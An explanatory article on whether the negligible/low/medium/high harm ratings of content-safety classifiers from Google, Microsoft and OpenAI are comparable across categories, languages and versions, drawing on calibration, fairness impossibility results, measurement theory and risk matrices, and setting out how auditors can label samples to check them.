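# Whether low, medium and high harm ratings mean the same across categories, languages and classifier versions

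## What low, medium and high harm ratings are

A safety classifier is a model that rates text or images for harm in each of several categories, such as harassment or sexual content. Companies that run chatbots, forums or image generators use classifiers to screen content, including what people type and what language models write. Some classifiers are small purpose-built models, while others, called guard models, use a language model to check prompts and responses.

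The rating can be a number, but many services return a band, which is one of a few ordered labels, typically negligible, low, medium and high. The developer can then write a rule such as "block medium and above" without knowing the underlying numbers. This works well only if medium means roughly the same thing for harassment and dangerous content, in Thai and English, and before and after an update. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of band.

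### From a text to a blocked response

*Safety and content filters*, the guide for Google Cloud customers, includes a code sample with a prompt instructing one of Google's Gemini language models to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The sample sets the filter to its strictest level in all four of its categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

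- The model writes a response, and the classifier gives that response a score in each category. The harassment score for probability is 0.716. The other three are below 0.0001.
- The classifier turns each score into a band by means of cut-points, the scores at which one band ends and the next begins. Here 0.716 comes out as medium, and the other three as negligible.
- The filter applies the blocking setting, the rule that says which bands to block. This developer chose `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, so a medium rating in harassment is enough. The user gets an empty response with the finish reason "SAFETY".

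The developer controls only the last step, the blocking setting. With `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, the same response would have gone through with the same score and band. Google controls the cut-points, and if it moved the start of medium from wherever it is now to 0.75, this response would become low without any change to the blocking setting.

The example is slightly odd because Google defines harassment as abusive comments aimed at another individual, and the universe is not one. Google does not print the response, so we can't tell whether the model insulted a person. For the same prompt in another programming language, the guide shows a harassment score of 0.00026 and no block. The classifier rates the response, and the model can write a different one on every call, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is inconsistent.

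### Probability and severity

Harm ratings come in two kinds, which use the same four words. A probability band indicates how likely the content is to violate a policy, and a severity level indicates how bad the harm would be.

Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for its Gemini API (the interface developers' programs use to call the model), illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences: "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". Google suggests that the first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader may well think the second more severe. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, gives more everyday examples. Friendly insults between comedians can score high on probability and low on severity, while a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence can score low on probability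 and high on severity.

So "high" on its own could refer to probability or severity. A high probability band on a mild insult means the text is very likely to be one, according to the classifier. A high severity level means the content would be very harmful if classified correctly, but doesn't show how likely the classification is to be correct. A developer who wants both facts needs both ratings, or a rule for combining them, such as the grid safety engineers call a risk matrix.

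### Google's scheme: two scores, four bands each

On Google Cloud, each response gets two scores between 0 and 1 in every category, one for probability and one for severity. Google divides each score into negligible, low, medium and high bands but does not publish the cut-points. A 2024 Google reference page describes the low band as "a low chance of being unsafe" and the other bands in the same way, without giving numbers.

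The example outputs in the Cloud guide do give a few fixed points:

| Score type | Category | Score | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Sexually explicit | 0.229 | Negligible |
| Probability | Harassment | 0.716 | Medium |
| Probability | Dangerous content | 0.954 | High |
| Severity | Harassment | 0.190 | Negligible |
| Severity | Hate speech | 0.285 | Low |
| Severity | Harassment | 0.308 | Medium |
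| Severity | Dangerous content | 0.434 | Medium |

If the same severity cut-points apply to all these examples, the low band starts above 0.190 and ends by 0.308, so it is less than 0.12 wide. The medium band starts where low ends and extends past 0.43. The bands are not quarters of the scale, because a severity of 0.308 would then be low rather than medium.

The two scores also seem to have different cut-points, because a probability of 0.229 is rated negligible while a severity of 0.308 is rated medium. The seven example rows don't rule out shared cut-points, but the low band would then have to fit entirely between 0.229 and 0.308, which would be oddly narrow.

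Another reason not to rely on these numbers is that the rows come from different categories, and Google does not state whether all categories share cut-points. The rows may also come from different models. The output with the 0.954 has no model name. In June 2026 Google printed the stubbed-toe output under code that called Gemini 2.5 Flash. By July the code called Gemini 3.5 Flash but the output was identical, so evidently someone updated the code without updating the numbers.

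Google also describes both scores as rounded to one decimal place, though the examples show about eight. A developer who logged only rounded scores could not work out the band from them, because 0.285 and 0.308 both become 0.3, and one of them is low and the other medium.

### One setting name, different rules

The same blocking setting does different things in different Google products. On the Cloud platform, according to Google, the default method is called `SEVERITY` but uses both probability and severity scores, and blocks a response when either reaches the chosen band. In the Gemini API guide, Google describes blocking on probability alone.

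A response in Google's example output shows the difference. Its hate speech probability is 0.110, rated negligible, and its severity is 0.285, rated low. Under `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, the Cloud default would block this response for hate speech, but the rule in the Gemini API guide would not.

The Cloud default is uncertain. Google's *SafetySetting*, the Cloud reference page for this setting, last updated in October 2025, gives probability as the default method. The Cloud console, a web page where customers can adjust the same filters by hand, uses only probability. For the Interactions API, a newer way of calling Gemini, Google lists both probability and severity, with probability as the default. Anyone who depends on these filters should set the method explicitly wherever the interface allows it, and test the result with an item that is low on one score and negligible on the other.

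Products also define the same category differently. The Cloud page defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments that target identity or protected attributes. The Gemini API guide defines it much more narrowly, as content that "promotes violence or incites hatred" on the basis of certain attributes. A sneering remark about a religion plausibly fits the Cloud definition but not the Gemini API one.

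### Which ratings a developer can still see

From Gemini 2.5 on, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason. Fixed protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, stay on regardless. For an auditor the default has an awkward side effect, because on the Cloud platform the `OFF` setting also stops the ratings from coming back. What remains visible depends on the route:

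- Through Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), a developer with the filter on gets everything: both scores, both bands and a flag for blocking.
- Through the Gemini Developer API, according to Google, the rating contains the probability band and the blocking flag, with no scores and no severity level.
- Through the Interactions API there are no ratings at all. The response format Google documents has no field for them, and a blocked request produces only an error with a code such as "safety".

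The useful setting for audits is `BLOCK_NONE`, which turns off blocking but still returns the ratings. Google restricts it on the Cloud platform, so not every customer there can use it. Ratings are also becoming less available. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the older interface still works, but that new agent features will arrive only through the Interactions API, which doesn't return ratings.

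### Microsoft's scheme: severity levels only

Microsoft's content filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Unlike Google, Microsoft defines these levels. Low means mild material, medium means moderate and high means severe, and each category has its own longer definitions with sample sentences. In the hate category, for example, "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low, and a statement that old people should stay in nursing homes instead of being hired is medium.

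Microsoft's text classifier rates content on eight levels, from 0 to 7. Microsoft can merge neighbouring pairs into four levels, 0, 2, 4 and 6, which stand for safe, low, medium and high. The level refers to the consequences of showing the content to someone. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter by default blocks content rated medium or high in all four categories, in both prompts and responses. If developers ask for annotations, Microsoft returns the category, the level and whether the filter blocked the content, even at levels the developer has chosen not to block.

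The standard annotations don't include a probability. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the service gives an example of a false positive in which the sentence "you are a good person" is rated as hate at level 4. A developer who receives that 4 can't distinguish it from a 4 assigned with near certainty.

Microsoft also uses "low" and "high" inconsistently. Each of its blocking settings is named after the lowest level it blocks, so "Low" blocks the most content. But Microsoft's table explaining the settings wrongly labels "Low" the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive. Its documentation for Windows AI features describes everything from level 3 up as high-risk, although a 3 counts as low on the four-level scale.

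### OpenAI's scheme: scores without bands

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, describes 13 categories, each with a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag, but no named bands. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so it is closer to Google's probability than to Microsoft's severity. In the sample output, for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.860 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.377 and is not. The guide does not give the score at which the flag switches on.

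OpenAI indicates severity through its categories, listing harassment with threats separately from harassment and graphic violence separately from violence. A developer who wants low, medium and high ratings has to set the score cut-offs. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) for each category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC measures how well the scores rank violations above harmless items, and 1 is perfect. It does not test whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation. If OpenAI halved every score, the ranking and the AUPRC would stay the same, but developers would have to halve their cut-points to flag the same items.

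### Calibration, base rate and observed rate

Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often violations occur. To check calibration, people carefully label a sample of rated items against the policy and count the violations. This gives the base rate, which is the share of all items in the traffic that are violations, and the observed rate in each band, which is the share of items in that band that the labellers find to be violations.

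The numbers below are invented. They describe 10,000 responses, of which 200 are violations, so the base rate is 2%. The last column gives the observed rates for the same classifier in an application where the base rate is 20%, assuming the classifier still puts the same share of violations and the same share of harmless responses in each band.

| Band | Items | Violations | Average score | Observed rate | Observed rate at a 20% base rate |
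| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 9,000 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Low | 600 | 30 | 0.30 | 5% | 39% |
| Medium | 300 | 72 | 0.50 | 24% | 79% |
| High | 100 | 80 | 0.85 | 80% | 98% |

In the first application, the medium band overstates the danger, because the average score is 0.50 but only 24% of the items are violations. In the rougher application, the same band with the same cut-points understates it. The classifier is the same, but the rougher application has more violations, so a larger share of the items rated medium are violations. A vendor that sells one classifier to thousands of customers therefore cannot give them all the same observed violation rate for "medium", however good the classifier is. Microsoft makes a related point when it declines to give a universally applicable estimate of its own service's accuracy.

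A band that represents the probability of a violation can be tested by measuring how many of its items are violations. Testing a severity level requires labellers to judge how bad each item is, because a band could contain only real violations and still have the wrong mix of mild and serious ones.

### The classifier, the traffic and the policy

A band that meant one thing in January can mean another in June. This is drift, and it has three sources.

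When a vendor retrains the classifier or moves a cut-point, the same text can get a different score or band. Vendors differ in how openly they make these changes. Google ties its Cloud filter to the model version, while OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service.

The traffic can change while the classifier stays fixed. The simplest change is a shift in the base rate, as the table shows. The content can also change, as when users adopt new slang or a new way of disguising a threat, and Microsoft warns that its service may be slow to detect such changes. More violations are then rated negligible, and the observed violation rate in that band can rise even if the base rate stays the same.

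The policy, meaning the written rules on what counts as a violation, can change too. In November 2025 Google still listed civic integrity, which covered election-related queries, as a Gemini API filter. By August 2026 it had marked that category as deprecated and listed one for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around the safety filters. A changed definition is harder to notice than a missing category. If a company switched its labellers from the broad Cloud definition of hate speech to the narrower one in the Gemini API guide, the labellers would find fewer violations in every band, even though the scores had not changed.

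## Deciding what a band has to mean

A developer who blocks "medium and above" for both hate speech and harassment is assuming that medium is the same in both categories. There are four plausible things that "the same" could mean here:

- The same score range: medium covers the same scores in both categories, for example 0.4 to 0.8.
- The same observed rate: the same share of the items rated medium are violations.
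- The same false-positive rate: a harmless item is equally likely to end up at medium or above.
- The same severity or cost: letting a medium item through does about as much damage in one category as in the other.

A classifier usually can't satisfy all four, so an auditor has to choose before testing anything.

### Same scores, different observed rates

The score range is the easiest to equalise, because the vendor only has to use the same cut-points everywhere. But using the same range guarantees little about what share of the items in a band are violations. Suppose medium runs from 0.4 to 0.8 for both hate speech and harassment, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. If most medium hate speech items score around 0.45 and most medium harassment items score around 0.75, about 45% of the hate speech items will be violations, compared with about 75% of the harassment items.

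Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a given risk score for criminal defendants can mean the same thing in two groups even when the share of people above a cut-off who reoffend differs between them. This can happen because the groups' scores are spread differently.

### Same error rates, different observed rates

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of violations (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless items (its false-positive rate) in each of two categories. An item is flagged if it falls in any band the developer has chosen to block. Violations make up 10% of traffic in one category and 1% in the other.

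| Per 10,000 items | 10% base rate | 1% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless items flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

The classifier is equally good at its job in both categories, and the lower base rate alone accounts for the drop.

The developer could try to fix this by raising the cut-point in the rare category. Chouldechova gives an equation that shows how far it would have to move. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *v* for the share of flags that are right:

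$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot s$$

At a 1% base rate and 80% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.45% for 64% of flags to be correct. In practice, a higher cut-point also misses more violations, so sensitivity would fall below 80%. If the developer requires a 5% false-positive rate in both categories, 64% is impossible at this base rate. Even a classifier that caught all 100 violations in 10,000 items would also flag 495 harmless ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct.

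### The impossibility results and their conditions

Fairness researchers encountered the same conflict in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups.

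Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their facts right. In those records, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, by the equation, a tool that is right equally often about both groups can match them on false-positive rate or on sensitivity, but not on both.

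Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that covers the whole range of scores. In their model a tool sorts people into bins and gives each bin a probability, which is close to how bands work. They ask for three things:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score for the true positives (here, violations) of both groups;
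- the same average score for the true negatives (here, harmless items) of both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Suppose violations average a score of *y* and harmless items a score of *x*. If the scores are calibrated, the average over all items equals the base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. This rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If two categories have the same *x* and *y*, they must also have the same *p*, unless prediction is perfect (*x* is 0 and *y* is 1). With violations averaging 0.6, for example, harmless items must average 0.044 at a 10% base rate and 0.004 at a 1% base rate.

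This argument uses only averages within each category, so it applies to harm categories as well as to groups of people, even though one text can count in several categories. It also applies to bands without published scores, because an auditor can use each band's observed rate as its score.

It doesn't affect the comparison between classifier versions. When an auditor runs the old and new versions on the same items, the base rate is the same for both. The new version can then match the old one on both observed rates and error rates, and the auditor can reasonably ask for both. Base rates are almost never equal across two categories and often differ between languages.

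### Adding the cost of mistakes

Equal observed rates may not be desirable. If missing a violation is *k* times as bad as blocking a harmless item, blocking is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For criminal risk tools, Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold is 28% when *k* is 2.6 and about 6% when it is 15.

Harm categories probably differ at least that much. Missing instructions for a weapon could be much worse than missing an insult. A developer who wants one blocking setting to give the same balance in every category should therefore want medium to start at a lower probability in the more dangerous ones. Medium then can't also have the same observed rate or the same score range in every category.

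It also requires someone to put the harms of hate speech and of weapons instructions on a common scale, which severity levels don't provide.

### Whether a comparison is meaningful

Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, has a test for comparisons of this kind. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Lengths can be multiplied by a constant, as when converting inches to feet. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well.

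*Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) counts a statement about measurements as meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted renumbering. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" is not meaningful because its truth depends on the unit, but "the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" is. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) gives the example of a speaker who claims to weigh a thousand times as much as the Statue of Liberty.

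Severity levels are ordinal. Below, each category starts with the numbers 1 to 3, and then harassment gets new ones.

| Level | Hate speech | Harassment | Harassment, renumbered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 30 |

"High hate is worse than medium harassment" is true when high is numbered 3 and medium 2, but false once medium harassment is renumbered 20. The new numbers still rank high harassment above medium and medium above low, which is all the harassment scale recorded. The statement is therefore meaningless if the two scales can be renumbered independently. If any renumbering has to apply to both scales, high hate stays above medium harassment and the statement is meaningful. Roberts's definition of a meaningful statement includes the word "independently" followed by a question mark, and whether harm bands can be compared across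 categories depends on how that question is answered.

Content rated high for hate may be worse than content rated medium for harassment, but the ratings alone don't show that. Anyone who thinks so is relying on what they imagine the content to be. A vendor could start "high" at slurs in the hate category and put threats of violence under "medium" in harassment, and many people would then consider the medium-rated content worse. Comparing the two scales requires evidence from outside them, such as people's judgments of examples from both categories side by side.

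Observed rates can be compared across categories. Suppes counts probability among the measurements that allow no renumbering, so 24% means the same thing in any category. "Medium hate speech is more often a violation than medium harassment" is therefore meaningful once someone has labelled enough examples of both. It is safest to treat a raw score as ordinal until someone has checked its calibration.

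### Averages of severity levels

Averages can mislead even within one category. In an example from Roberts, people rate the loudness of two groups of machines from 1 to 5. The first group gets 5, 3 and 1, and the second gets 4, 4 and 2, so the second has the higher average, 3.33 to 3. If the five ratings are renumbered 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, which keeps their order, the first group has the higher average, 65 to 63.3. Microsoft's levels are also numbers (0, 2, 4 and 6), so they are easy to average in the same way. Medians avoid this problem, as does the share of items at or above a given level.

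Statisticians have argued for decades about how seriously to take this. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, and thought banning it would probably do no good. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that using his scale types ignores early criticisms and later advances in data analysis. Mayo-Wilson argues in *Measured Inference* that even if scale types put no limits on statistics, they would still matter for the scientific conclusions people draw from the statistics.

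The middle position seems right for harm bands. If the average level in a log rises from 1.2 to 1.4, it doesn't follow that the content got worse, because another equally good way of numbering the bands might show a fall. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, notes that such reversals are less likely when the two sets of ratings are similarly spread out. On that basis, averaging one category's levels from week to week is probably tolerable, but averaging across categories is much riskier.

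### Comparable levels in economics

Economists have the same difficulty with well-being, since one person's utility scale may not match another's. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had covered only full comparability between people and no comparability at all. He set out to address the cases in between.

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the results that followed, and defines each kind of comparability by how people's well-being scales may be renumbered. If each person's scale can be renumbered separately, we can't tell who is better off. If all the scales must be renumbered in the same way, levels are comparable, so we can say that Ann is better off than Bob but not by how much. The claim that "medium is equally severe in every category" likewise compares levels of severity, but not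 the size of the differences between them.

Levels that are comparable across categories support rating a text by its worst category, but not by the sum of its levels, because the sum depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one text is rated high (3) for hate and safe (0) for harassment, and another is rated medium (2) for both. Adding the levels makes the second text worse, by 4 to 3. If high is numbered 10 instead of 3 on both scales, the first text is worse, by 10 to 4. Rating each text by its worst category makes the first text worse under either numbering.

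Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for the case where people's utilities can't be compared at all. The only rule that then meets two mild conditions is to follow one person and ignore everyone else. The conditions are that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, and that small changes in utility don't make the ranking jump. For harm ratings, the equivalent would be to go by one category, such as hate speech, and ignore the rest. The theorem assumes that utilities can take any value, so it suggests this result for a four-level scale but doesn't prove it.

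In practice, an auditor may be able to compare some ratings across categories but not others, as in Sen's partial cases. If human raters place medium harassment between 1.5 and 2.5 on the hate scale, the auditor can rank high hate above it but can't tell whether medium harassment is worse than medium hate.

Even if levels are comparable across categories, ratings need to be weighted by harm before they are added up. Roberts describes an air pollution index from the early 1970s that added up emissions by mass. Carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total, although it is far less harmful per unit than pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. US standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide but only 330 of nitrogen oxides. Once researchers weighted each pollutant by its harm, carbon monoxide dropped to just over 2% of the total. A monthly report that adds up the "high" ratings in every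 category has the same weakness, because a category with many fairly harmless highs can dominate the total.

### Combining probability with severity

A developer who gets both a probability band and a severity level has to combine two different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss the general problem in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* and describe two obvious solutions. One is to "dumb down" the richer scale, for instance by cutting probabilities into bands, which loses information. The other is to "smart up" the poorer scale by giving the severity levels numbers, but those numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

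A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to show that there is no acceptable way to combine the two ratings. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem depends on an overly restrictive idea of measurement. They don't recommend a particular method, so whoever combines the ratings still has to defend the one they choose.

The usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid with probability bands on one side, severity levels on the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that organisations use these grids in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions. The grids can also rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks ranked wrongly under a US military standard.

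Harm bands can easily have the same fault. Suppose medium probability runs from 0.3 to 0.6, with high above that, and medium severity runs from 10 to 100 in some common unit. A text with probability 0.59 and severity 95 is medium on both. A text with probability 0.61 and severity 11 is high on probability and medium on severity, so it gets the higher priority, even though its expected harm (probability times severity) is 6.7 and the first text's is 56.

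Cox's most damaging result, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains it, is that choosing at random would do better than using a risk matrix when the probability of risks falls as their severity rises. Google's examples of friendly insults and medical discussions follow this pattern. The table below adds a veiled threat and invented numbers, with harm above 100 counted as high severity. It compares two rules. The first blocks content if either probability or severity is rated high, which is how Google's Cloud default works at its most lenient blocking setting. The second blocks content if both are rated at least medium.

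| Text | Probability | Cost if a violation | Expected cost | Either is high | Both at least medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly insult | 0.95 (high) | 1 (low) | 0.95 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Medical discussion | 0.05 (low) | 200 (high) | 10 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Veiled threat | 0.50 (medium) | 40 (medium) | 20 | Allowed | Blocked |

The "either" rule gets all three texts wrong, allowing only the one with the highest expected harm. The "both" rule does well on these three but fails on a text with a probability of 0.2 and a harm of 500. It allows that text because the probability band is low, even though the expected harm is 100, five times that of the veiled threat.

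Ranking by expected harm avoids these mistakes, but it requires calibrated probabilities and harms measured in a common unit. Multiplying a probability by a severity level of 2, 4 or 6 doesn't meet those requirements. Suppes gives a similar example, in which a psychologist divides ordinal test scores by age. Renumbering the scores without changing their order reverses which of two people comes out ahead.

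Defenders of risk matrices mostly don't dispute the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists Cox's objections and agrees that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. The defence is that matrices get people talking, keep a workshop on track and bring some consistency to priorities, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. That is reasonable for a team deciding on its policy, but it hardly applies to an automatic filter, which removes responses without any discussion.

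A grid can at least be consistent, but many aren't. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers it covered had illogically coloured grids, in which some red cells (unacceptable) were less risky than some yellow ones (monitor). An auditor can check for this by calculating the lowest and highest expected cost in each cell. With the numbers above, the cell for medium probability and medium severity runs from 3 to 60, and the cell for high probability and medium severity runs from 6 to 100. These ranges overlap so much that ranking one cell above the other means little.

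### Which claim each use needs

For a review queue, the observed rate matters most, because it determines how much of their time reviewers spend on harmless items. In the base-rate example, they would read fewer than two flagged items per violation in the common category and about seven in the rare one.

Trend reports instead need the false-positive rate and the sensitivity to hold steady, while the observed rate should move with the base rate. If either of the first two changes, readers can learn little from a trend in flags. For example, if violations in the rare category doubled, to a 2% base rate, flags would rise only from 575 to 650 per 10,000 items. If violations stayed the same and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%, flags would rise to 674.

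Google and Microsoft use band names too differently for the names to be useful in comparing vendors. A fairer method is to run both classifiers on the same labelled items, choose settings at which they flag about the same share of the harmless ones, and see which catches more violations. The shares will match only roughly, because there are only three or four bands to choose from.

When a band is used to block text, what it has to mean depends on what the developer has promised. If the aim is to minimise total damage, the developer needs to know both how often text in each band is observed to be harmful and how much damage each kind of error does. If the aim is to treat harmless text equally in Thai and English, the false-positive rates must be equal in both languages, which is closer to what psychometricians test with invariance models. Giving a band the same score range everywhere isn't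 enough for either aim.

| Use | What has to be the same | What else it may need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | The balance of costs for items at the cut-point | Equal false-positive rates, if users with harmless text should get equal treatment |
| Queueing for review | The observed rate in each band | Comparable severity levels, if the worst items should come first |
| Reporting trends | The false-positive rate and sensitivity over time | Cost weights, if the report adds categories together |
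| Comparing vendors | The false-positive rate on the same labelled items | One set of human severity labels, if the vendors report severity |

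## Checking probability bands in each harm category

If a medium rating is supposed to correspond to the same observed rate for hate speech and harassment, an auditor can check by labelling medium-rated items from both categories. The hard parts are drawing the right sample and finding enough items in the rare categories.

### Sampling and labelling

1. Log the ratings of ordinary traffic with blocking off, or at least store what the filter blocks. Otherwise the top bands will be empty.
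2. Treat each combination of band and category as a cell, and draw the same number of items at random from every cell. A plain random sample would consist almost entirely of negligible items.
3. Shuffle the items and hide the scores and bands. A labeller who knows that the classifier said "high" is likely to lean towards agreeing.
4. Have two people judge each item against the written policy for that category, with a third to settle disagreements.
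5. Calculate each cell's observed rate with a confidence interval, and compare the same band across categories.

Labellers have to answer a question specific to the category, such as "is this harassment under our policy?", because a text can be harmful in a different way. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that gives each text 14 category scores. At one cut-off, the model caught 76.4% of harmful requests about illegal activities if a high score in any category counted, but only 66.4% if the score had to be the one for illegal activities. An auditor who asked only "is this harmful?" would count some violations under the wrong category.

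Labels from public datasets are a poor substitute. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check ten public test sets against the team's own policy, and both models disagreed with the original label on about 16% of items. Nearly nine in ten of those items had been labelled harmful.

Language models can also do the labelling, but less accurately. The jury of models that labelled the Iris training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Suppose labels are wrong 12% of the time in both directions. A cell with a true violation rate of 5% will then appear to have a rate of 16%, and cells with true rates of 30% and 45% will appear to have rates of 35% and 46%. The gap between the last two shrinks from 15 points to 11, so the auditor needs more labels to detect it.

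Near-duplicate texts can also skew the check. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. If a chatbot's stock refusal falls in the medium band, hundreds of copies could fill the cell. The auditor should draw distinct texts, or at least report how much of the cell one phrase takes up.

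Finally, an auditor who takes equal samples from each band can't pool them without weighting to estimate how much of the traffic violates the policy. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, the bands had observed rates of 0.2%, 5%, 24% and 80%. Pooling equal numbers from each would give an estimate of 27%. To get the correct 2%, the auditor has to weight each band's rate by its share of the traffic.

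### How many labels it takes

Suppose an auditor labels 200 items per cell and gets these (invented) results, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula near 0% and 100%:

| Band | Hate speech: violations | Observed rate | Harassment: violations | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 0 | 0% (0–1.9%) | 1 | 0.5% (0.1–2.8%) |
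| Low | 14 | 7% (4–11%) | 18 | 9% (6–14%) |
| Medium | 60 | 30% (24–37%) | 90 | 45% (38–52%) |
| High | 164 | 82% (76–87%) | 170 | 85% (79–89%) |

The medium bands clearly differ, with a gap of 15 points and a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. With the same rates but only 60 labels per cell, the interval would run from −2 to 32, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the two bands were the same. A lower base rate alone can produce this gap, so the classifier may not be at fault, but a developer who wants equal observed rates has to address it either way.

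The usual formula for the number of labels per cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rates to tell apart | Labels per cell |
| --- | --- |
| 30% and 45% | 160 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
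| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

Four categories with four bands each make 16 cells, so 160 labels per cell comes to 2,560 in total. Each band has six pairs of categories to compare, which makes 24 comparisons. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about one of the 24 would look significant even if every band matched. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 24, raises the number of labels needed per cell from 160 to about 310. An auditor with a small budget would probably do better to choose in advance the comparison that matters most, which is usually in the lowest band the developer blocks.

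To show that two bands are the same, the auditor has to set a tolerance, for example 10 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside it. A non-significant difference isn't enough. If both true rates are 30%, a standard equivalence test with that tolerance needs about 360 labels per cell for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

### Earlier checks of score ranges

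Researchers have run simpler versions of this check. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared human labels with score ranges from Google's Perspective API, a service that rates comments for toxicity. The share of comments that raters labelled toxic rose with the score but reached only about half in the highest range. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also found that raters labelled fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 as toxic.

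A likely reason is that Perspective's developers normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports. Ordinary comment sections are much less toxic, so scores that were right for the dataset would be too high for them.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a project on safety data for models that handle images and text, comes closer to a band audit. It sorted the combined verdicts of three guard models into five ordered levels, then measured how often the items in each level were really unsafe:

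| Level | Requests | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The order holds in both columns, but the middle levels differ by 7 to 9 points between prompts and responses. An auditor should therefore keep prompts and responses in separate cells, which doubles the labelling.

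### Why rare categories are the hard case

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports how common several kinds of harm are in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Sexual content makes up 5.93%, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%.

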